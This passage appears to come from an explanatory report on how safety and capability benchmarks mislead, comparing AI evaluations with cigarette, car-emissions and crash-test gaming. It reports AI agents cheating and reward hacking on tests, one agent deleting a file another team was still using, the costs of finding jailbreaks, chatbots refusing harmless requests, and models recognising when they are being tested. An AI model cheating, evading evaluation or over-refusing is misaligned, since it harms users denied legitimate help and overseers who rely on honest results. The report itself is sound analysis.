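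The overall score, the average of the ten categories, ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Nine categories give the percentage of episodes or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far an agent's forecasts shift towards the user's opinion or financial interest, so the overall score isn't strictly a rate.

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks. One of them measures *reward hacking*, or exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). It counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one case,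 an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. iAfrica lists results for three models that also appear in CheatBench.

| Model | CheatBench, overall | Frontier Hazard Tracker, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The levels differ because the two tests count different acts in different situations. CheatBench mostly tests whether an agent will look up answers it should have worked out alone, and it makes succeeding honestly hard. The agent that deleted the file had no answer to look up, and did wrong by harming another team. An agent that always hunts for answer keys but is careful with other people's files would do badly on CheatBench and well in the file-deletion scenario. A buyer can't tell from either percentage how often the model will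 cheat in an office, where opportunities to do so may be much rarer.

This comparison leaves out OpenAI's Astra because the two tests covered different versions of the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker in December, so the gap can't be attributed to the tests alone.

CheatBench's average also hides differences between types of task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has an overall score of 72%, against 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but in software engineering Sol never cheated and Muse Spark cheated on half of the tasks. A company that wants an agent to fix code would wrongly choose Muse Spark if it went by the overall score.

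An agent's score also depends on its *harness*, the program that gives the model tools and passes its actions to the computer. Phan and colleagues tested each of six models in its developer's own harness and in a general-purpose one. Muse Spark's average cheating rate, excluding sycophancy, was 41.6% in its developer's harness, the lowest of the six, and 96.6% in the general-purpose one, the highest. The other five models' rates each changed by less than 12 percentage points.

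Small changes of wording also had large effects. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. An agent told to beat the best algorithms may reasonably think that it can use one. Mantas Mazeika, one of the paper's authors, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that businesses can sometimes manage cheating with instructions such as "Do your own work". Such reminders reduced cheating in the benchmark, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them.

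It is unclear whether these scores just track capability. AISI tested five leading models 475 times each for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated and that stronger models did not cheat more often. But Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues than several current models and used a smaller share of those they found. Five models are too few to settle the question, and older models differ from newer ones in many ways besides capability.

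Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It also sells testing to model developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, a chip maker that also makes AI models. The collaboration doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia's results, since its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on it succeeded 94.3% of the time.

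### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures a model's safeguards by how many dollars it would cost an attacker to find a *universal jailbreak*, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models to look for universal jailbreaks, then worked out the cost for an attacker with the same toolkit.

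Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every domain, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The dollar figure is closer to a measure of risk than a refusal rate is, because it gives some indication of how much effort an attacker needs. It is still a proxy, because it depends on FAR.AI's toolkit, and the researchers say that an expert who learns from each attempt could probably find many more ways past the safeguards. An answer that gets past the safeguards may also be useless to the attacker, like many of the answers from the scientific agent DrugAgent.

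FAR.AI published the ranking together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that other developers' models already resist. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a model that fails can "readily be jailbroken" for help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, but a model that passes is not guaranteed to be secure. The standard is therefore useful for identifying insecure models, provided that people don't treat a pass as proof of security. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public purchasing. Purchasing departments would then have a list of suppliers that passed, which they could mistake for a list of secure ones.

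FAR.AI isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks. It tests models before release for many leading developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a second "AI Security Leaderboard", put Grok 4.7 in third place with a security score of 93.31, whereas an earlier Grok was the weakest of the four models FAR.AI tested. The newer version may have better safeguards, or the two tests may reward different things. In another edition, F5 Labs reported that three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had each lost between 10 and 18 points since the previous edition. It seems more likely that the test changed than that all three models did. If a contract had required a score of 90, two of the three versions would have qualified in the earlier edition and none in the later one.

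### When the marking decides the result

Cheating also complicates capability tests, because testers have to decide how to mark a task that a model completed dishonestly. The nonprofit METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model had cheated extensively (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*), and the estimate depends on how METR treats the affected runs.

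Marking a cheated run as a failure lowers the estimate and can understate the model's ability, since it may have been able to do the task honestly. Marking the run as a success raises the estimate but gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out normally gives a figure in between. That could also bias the result, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, which would make the remaining tasks easier than the full set. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the marking rule.

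Estimates of how often models cheat vary even more. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

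NIST's percentage is a share of all logs, not just the successful ones. The definitions of cheating also differ. The full paper, *Every Model Cheats*, explains that the new audit counted failed attempts to cheat and any web search that named the challenge, while the 3.4% audit counted searches only if the model had downloaded a published solution. Under the broader rule, a model that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the challenge honestly still counts as cheating. That rule may be right for judging whether a model can be trusted, but it will understate how many challenges the model can solve. Some of the increase may also be real, because the audits covered different models.

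### A fixed test and the questions behind it

Even with perfect marking, a score can measure two different things, which NIST distinguishes in NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026). Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, while *generalized accuracy* is an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators need different methods to calculate them.

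If the chatbot that refused 352 of 400 harmful requests always gives the same answer to the same request, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 88%, and repeating the test will give the same score. But if the 400 requests are a random sample of all such requests, a standard calculation can only put its refusal rate on that wider population between about 85% and 91%.

The range can be much wider if the requests resemble each other. Suppose a test consists of 40 requests, each written in ten different wordings. If the chatbot nearly always treats the ten versions alike, the test contains little more information than 40 separate requests would, and the range grows to roughly 78% to 98%. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gives only "88%, from 400 requests".

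NIST suggests using generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that can estimate how difficult each question is and how well each AI model does. If the evaluator specifies them correctly, these methods can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages. But they can't make the test questions representative of real use. If a benchmark's designers never thought of a certain kind of request, the wider population of questions that the method describes won't include it.

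### Large gaps and small ones

Imperfect scores can still be useful when the differences between models are large. Even if FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5 were ten times too low, breaking its safeguards would cost $580, compared with more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. Differences over time can be just as clear. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although his team eventually broke every system it tested.

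The 67-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 on CheatBench is also hard to dismiss, because it is larger than any change that came from switching harnesses, including Muse Spark's 55-point jump. Opus 5.5's score of 11% may partly reflect its own developer's software, since the model was not among the six in the harness comparison. But Gray Swan used different scenarios and a different definition, and also found Opus 5.5 far below Grok 4.7. Convergent validity requires this kind of agreement, so it is reasonable to believe that Opus 5.5 is less inclined to cheat than Grok 4.7.

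Scores also tend to improve when people use and argue about them. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of early thermometers, whose conflicting readings showed scientists that they needed a more reliable liquid. Disagreements between today's trackers could help in the same way, as long as testers are free to change their methods.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 46% and 47% on CheatBench, a one-point difference that a few episodes or a reworded prompt could reverse. A rule that set the maximum score at 46% would allow Fable 5.1 and exclude Astra, even though Fable 5.1 cheated on every knowledge-work task and Astra cheated on only 55% of them.

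## Products designed to pass the test

A score can also mislead because manufacturers design the product around the test, often openly and within the rules. Every test has to set specific conditions, and a product can do unusually well under exactly those conditions. With cigarettes and cars, the gap between test results and ordinary use became very large. Crash tests had a similar problem, but the cars also became safer. Researchers have measured comparable side effects in chatbots that refuse harmful requests and in language models adjusted to produce less toxic text.

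### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices advertising, issued guidance that let cigarette companies state tar and nicotine yields if they measured them with the Cambridge Filter Method, in which a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from the cigarette once a minute. Most public health officials then believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer, and the commission wanted smokers to have uniform figures. But companies could not suggest that a lower yield reduced the danger to health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes*.

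Manufacturers found that they could lower the yield by putting tiny holes in the filter. When the machine puffs, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. But a person who draws harder gets much more smoke, and smokers can cover the holes with their lips or fingers. CancerNetwork quoted David Burns, a professor of medicine, as calling this the industry's "perfect cigarette", because companies could advertise less tar while giving smokers a satisfying dose of nicotine.

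Smokers can defeat the holes without knowing about them. People addicted to nicotine tend to smoke until they have had enough of it, which researchers call *compensation*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Guidance Allowing 'FTC Method' Claims for Cigarettes Rescinded* (2008) quotes the commission as saying that smokers of lower-rated cigarettes "take bigger, deeper, or more frequent puffs".

In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM retested 100 cigarette brands using a procedure that blocks the ventilation holes in the filter and takes larger, more frequent puffs. Tar readings were 2 to 26 times higher than in the standard test. The harsher procedure doesn't reproduce how any particular person smokes either. But the increase varied so much between brands that smokers couldn't use the standard figures to compare them, as they could have if every reading had doubled.

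Burns was the senior scientific editor of Monograph 13, the main official review of the evidence (National Cancer Institute, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields*, 2001). Monograph 13 concluded that ultra-low-tar cigarettes do not reduce what smokers take in, because people smoke them more intensively. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds considered this conclusion important enough that its own researchers tested it in *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake of 'tar'* (Robinson, Stiles and colleagues, 2002).

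The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its guidance in November 2008, after 42 years. When it proposed the withdrawal that July, the commission said the yields gave no meaningful information about how much tar and nicotine smokers receive, or even about which brands would give them less. It also noted that manufacturers had changed cigarette designs over the years in ways that made compensation easier. The commission had known for some time that the test was inadequate, and in her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour pointed out that it had long called for a new one. She described the withdrawal as only a first step.

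The European Union limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, measured by a standard machine method much like the American one. The 2014 Tobacco Products Directive kept both the limits and the machine test but banned manufacturers from printing the yields on packs. Manufacturers can still meet the limits by giving a cigarette enough ventilation. In the Dutch retest, only one of the 100 brands stayed within them.

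### Cars that are cleaner in the laboratory

European regulators used to measure a car's carbon dioxide emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A professional driver drove the car on rollers, like a treadmill, through a fixed sequence of speeds and accelerations. For about a decade, the results mattered mainly for fuel labels and advertising. In 2007, the EU announced a mandatory limit on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and several countries began to base car taxes on the test results. A manufacturer that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car, according to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019).

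Reynaert and Sallee describe how manufacturers could prepare a car for the test. They could remove optional equipment to save weight, take off the side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting modified cars. Manufacturers could also tune an engine to be especially efficient at the speeds in the test. None of this required illegal software like the kind Volkswagen's diesel cars used to recognise an emissions test.

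Manufacturers could also exploit the roller settings. To imitate a road, the rollers must resist the wheels about as much as air and tyres would, and manufacturers supplied the values for this resistance. Independent laboratories measured higher values. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that the manufacturers' values accounted for more than a third of the gap between official and real emissions, and that tolerances in the laboratory procedure accounted for more than half.

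Tietge and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), combined fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Cars sold new in 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test. For cars sold new in 2017 the gap was 39%, which cost an average driver about €400 a year more in fuel than the test result implied.

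Some of the growth in the gap had causes other than gaming. More cars had air conditioning, which stays off during the test. But driving habits don't explain the trend, and the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. The timing also suggests gaming. Reynaert and Sallee followed more than 250,000 Dutch drivers and found that the gap was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, then rose sharply to over 50% for the 2014 model year. They estimate that about 65% of the official gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false. Most of their drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which probably makes the gap larger but doesn't explain why it grew.

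Car buyers may have gained from this deception on balance. Honest compliance would have raised prices or pushed people into cars they liked less, and gaming let manufacturers avoid some of this. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained much more from lower prices than they lost by choosing cars on false information. The gaming still harmed the climate, and the policy roughly tripled the profit a firm could make by being the only one to cheat.

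In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is meant to resemble real driving more closely. It also required new cars, from 2021, to carry a device that records how much fuel they actually use. The *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (European Commission, 2024) used the first of these data and put the gap between official and real-world figures at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, about half of what it had been under the old test. The sample was small and contained too many heavy cars. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used records for nearly 8 million cars and found an average gap of 18% for combustion and ordinary hybrid cars registered in 2021, and 19% for those registered in 2023.

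A gap of this size doesn't prove gaming, since no laboratory test can reproduce every condition on the road. The Commission had expected a gap of about 16%. It found that the average gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32% across manufacturers, so a regulator can't accurately correct the official figures by adding the same percentage to each. Two cars with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre could emit 132 and 158 grams on the road.

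It is also too early to say whether the gap is growing again for these cars. The increase of one percentage point is based on 13% of the cars registered in 2023, and changing the averaging method shifts the result by more than one point. ACEA, the carmakers' association, objected to an earlier ICCT study on similar grounds, telling Euractiv that there was too little official data to establish a trend.

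The long-run effect is clearer. The table compares the fall in official emissions with the fall in emissions on the road. The road figure in the top row is calculated by applying the gaps from Tietge and colleagues to the official averages, and the second row comes from ICCT (2024).

| New cars | Period | Official fall | Fall on the road | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2001–2017 | 30% | about 10% | Tietge and colleagues |
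| Combustion and ordinary hybrid | 2009–2022 | 19.5% | 5.8% | ICCT |
| All | 2018–2023 | 28% | 15% | Díaz and colleagues |
| All except zero-emission | 2018–2023 | 16% | 1% | Díaz and colleagues |

In the top two rows, roughly a third of the official improvement occurred in real driving, which is close to what Reynaert and Sallee found with different methods. Since 2018, the real improvement has come almost entirely from electric cars.

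### Plug-in hybrids and the driver who recharges

The gap is much wider for plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. Their official emissions figure depends on a *utility factor*, the share of driving that regulators assume is electric. Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running. If regulators assume that 80% of its driving is electric, its official figure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 grams per kilometre. If the actual share is 20%, it emits 0.8 × 150 = 120 grams per kilometre.

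A manufacturer can lower a plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure by fitting a larger battery, because regulators assume that people will drive a car with a longer electric range more on electricity, even though the owner may never plug it in. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figure. For those registered in 2023, the gap was 401%, so they emitted about five times their official figure. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, a campaign group's analysis of the official fuel-meter data, reports that the gap has widened further. According to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, average real emissions rose from 138 grams for cars registered in 2023 to 145 for those registered in 2024, while the average official figure fell from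 28 to 24.

As with cigarettes, the test assumes how people use the product, but regulators now have a record of how drivers use their cars. The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. Carmakers want the EU to cancel the second correction, and New Energy World reported in June 2026 that an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze further changes. So even very good evidence of a gap between the test and actual use doesn't ensure that regulators will correct it, because by then manufacturers have built their plans around the favorable number.

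### The untested passenger seat

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, rates cars by crashing them. In 2012 it introduced the *small overlap* test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. The test simulates the front corner of a car hitting a tree. Such crashes are especially dangerous because the impact misses the car's main energy-absorbing structure. The institute tested only the driver's side because many cars carry no passenger.

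By 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. The institute then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one would have earned a good rating for that side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

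The poor performer was the 2015 Toyota RAV4, whose front structure was visibly different on the two sides. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. Two other models looked symmetrical but were also noticeably weaker on the passenger's side. The engineers thought the manufacturers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side.

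Not every difference was deliberate. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals in place can also brace the driver's side, and in at least two of the seven models the differences were small enough to be chance. But ordinary car design is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the RAV4 did well when the institute ran its older *moderate overlap* test on the passenger's side. Many models also go through that test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so manufacturers have a reason to make both sides strong. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers lacked that reason to strengthen the passenger's side for it.

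This was a milder failure than the cigarette yields. The driver's protection was real, and the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more models sooner. The rating misled only people who thought it covered everyone in the front of the car.

In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side too, and required a good or acceptable result for its 2018 top award. AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. These were different models from the SUVs, so the comparison doesn't show how much any manufacturer had improved. According to Consumer Reports, only 15 vehicles met the stricter conditions for the top award at first. By 2023 almost every car the institute tested rated good on both sides.

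The crash tests are also evidence that a product designed for a test can still get better, which is the main reply to people who distrust all targets. The institute compared its driver's-side ratings with police records of frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in such a crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reductions were 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal. The researchers adjusted for the type and weight of the car and for the driver's characteristics, though people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully in ways the records miss. On the other hand, the records could not separate small overlap crashes from other frontal ones, so the benefit in the crashes the test imitates is probably larger.

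The car emissions targets produced some real gains too. Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, attributes a 14% drop in official emissions to gaming and better technology. The mix seems to depend on what manufacturers have to do to raise the score. A door pillar strengthened for a crash test still protects the driver afterwards, but a mechanic can remove tape from the bodywork once an emissions test is over. Regulators can roughly check a new test by asking what the cheapest way to pass it would be and whether that would benefit customers.

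### Chatbots that refuse harmless questions

The easiest way to pass a test that scores refusals is to refuse more of everything. Researchers use the term *over-refusal* for when a chatbot turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built XSTest to measure it, with 250 safe prompts such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them when run with its original standing instructions.

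Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *OR-Bench*. They used language models to write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, then gave 32 models both these and truly harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). A buyer who chose a model only by its score for refusing harmful prompts would therefore have been selecting largely for a general tendency to refuse. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use, and newer models may do better.

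Over-refusal can also cause harm. For example, a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, but a safety score that counts only refusals of harmful requests does not fall when a model refuses to answer.

Developers can reduce the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless questions if they measure both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did so at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using separate models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. An early version resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In automated tests of the improved version, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that much of the earlier over-refusal was unnecessary for security. China's cap on refusals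 of legitimate questions makes it harder to pass by refusing everything, provided the test's legitimate questions resemble those people really ask.

### Less toxic text, at a cost

An earlier experiment shows more directly how optimising a safety score can damage something the score doesn't measure. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to make a language model produce less toxic text. They used Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates how toxic a passage is likely to seem. They removed high-scoring text from the training data, filtered the model's output, and steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text.

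These methods lowered the toxicity scores substantially, but they also made the model worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, such as African American English. This likely happened because the rating tool tended to give such text high toxicity scores even when it was harmless, so the methods suppressed it along with abusive text. This loss could not show up in the toxicity score, because a model that avoids a subject will rarely say anything toxic about it.

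The score also became less informative as it improved. After the strongest interventions, human raters often disagreed with the tool about the passages it still rated as highly toxic. Much of this text was harmless, so lowering the score further would have meant removing more harmless text. The models are now old, and developers no longer rely on this kind of filtering alone. The experiment is still useful because the researchers changed a model's training and output and measured the effects, whereas *OR-Bench* only compares finished models.

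### How far the comparison goes

These AI studies measure the side effects but not the developers' motives. For cars, the gap widened after governments attached money to the official figure, but *OR-Bench* does not compare results from before and after a refusal score became a target. A developer that didn't care about any benchmark may still have made its chatbot too cautious because it feared bad publicity or used crude training methods.

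The comparison with smokers' compensation is only an analogy so far. A person who wants harmful help can reword the request or try another chatbot, much as a smoker can cover the holes in a filter. Security researchers have shown that persistent attackers often succeed, but their results don't show how much harmful help ordinary users get in practice. For cars, fuel meters in millions of vehicles measure the equivalent, which is how much fuel drivers use on the road.

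The CheatBench results offer a closer parallel to the passenger's seat. Meta's Muse Spark cheated far more often in a general-purpose harness than in Meta's own. The cause is unknown. Meta may have concentrated on the setting it expected people to test, or its harness may restrain the model for reasons unrelated to testing.

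## Systems that behave differently under test

The gap between official and real carbon dioxide emissions grew largely because manufacturers prepared cars for the test in ways that the rules did not forbid. Volkswagen went further by equipping its diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use too, and there is some evidence that they behave better when they detect signs of a test. Nobody has to program this behavior, so it can happen without any developer knowing.

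### How the Volkswagen software worked

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the US, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful exhaust gases, were about to take effect. The company admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that supervisors had realised they could not design an engine that met the limits and sold well enough. Employees instead created software to cheat the emissions test. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

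An emissions test on rollers is easy to recognise because regulators publish its pattern of speeds, which lets any laboratory repeat the test. The main American test of this kind lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how the cars recognised the test pattern, based on engine software and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, though almost any ordinary start would pass these checks. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time elapsed. Later versions held up to seven pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at every moment of a known test. Once the distance had fallen outside every pair, ruling out all of those tests, the software switched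 to its road settings.

Until then, the software treated the drive as a test. This default was safer for Volkswagen because nobody would notice a car running too cleanly on the road, but a car in road mode would fail a test.

The switch could change how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculation lowers NOx but produces more soot, which puts more load on the soot filter. In a complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, New York's attorney general said the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, far short of the 120,000 Volkswagen had to guarantee. On larger engines, the software also reduced the dose of AdBlue, a fluid that breaks down NOx. The lower dose allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the boot.

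In 2012 parts began to fail in some Volkswagen cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when they detected a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn it when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

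Other manufacturers had used simpler methods. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and the official test was always run with it off. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X that made the car clean its NOx trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when the European test, which took about 20 minutes, would be over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, but a timer can have the same effect without detecting one.

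### Three cars on Californian roads

The ICCT commissioned road tests of American diesels to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible, not to look for cheating, according to slides from CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that ran the tests.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills. One emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. In the official test at a Californian government laboratory, the two worst cars emitted roughly half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed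 that both were Volkswagens.

The researchers could find this gap without knowing anything about the software, but they couldn't tell from the gap alone what caused it. They warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles from a sample of three. For more than a year Volkswagen offered regulators technical explanations and supposed repairs, until its engineers admitted the truth in September 2015. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars involved in the United States at about 590,000, with emissions up to 40 times the standard. The settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the gap.

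### Europe adds a road test

In Europe, the problem extended beyond one company's software. Diesel cars that met the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on average in real driving, according to *Clean Mobility*, a set of answers from the European Commission.

The Commission had been working on a road test since 2007, before the scandal, according to the EU's Joint Research Centre. New models have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test since September 2017. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. ICCT (2016) describes the plan to cut this to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020. Part of the allowance covers the lower accuracy of portable equipment. The European Court of Auditors reports that countries must also check cars already in use, and that independent groups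 may run their own tests.

Software that looks for a fixed pattern of speeds is much less useful when the route and traffic vary. TU Dresden (2025) used roadside sensors to measure passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and concludes that the change to road testing finally brought diesel NOx emissions into line with requirements. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* also reports that emissions fell a lot, but that most diesels built under the new rules still emitted too much in Edinburgh and Glasgow in 2021. Some of the disagreement may be about which limit is used, since a car can exceed 80 milligrams on the road and still be legal.

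### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or examining and changing its internal activity.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Working with the UK's AISI, they assembled 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed records to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone was likely to use the answer or to grade it. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

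Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. But this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

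The measurement also picks up things other than awareness. Every model that judged the records rated Claude Opus 4.5's work as more like real use than other models' work, so a study with many of its records could rank models differently from one with few. In one experiment, which model wrote the record explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal whether it suspects a test without suggesting the idea to it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some remark that the situation looks artificial. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in some of its tests. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose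 from 20% to 80% over the course of training, according to the Anthropic system card that Li and colleagues cite. The tests differed, so these figures don't show that one company's models are more aware of being tested than another's.

These rates are a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but that is weak evidence of how often they recognise one. A drop in the rate could therefore mean that the tests have become more convincing, or only that the model has stopped commenting on them.

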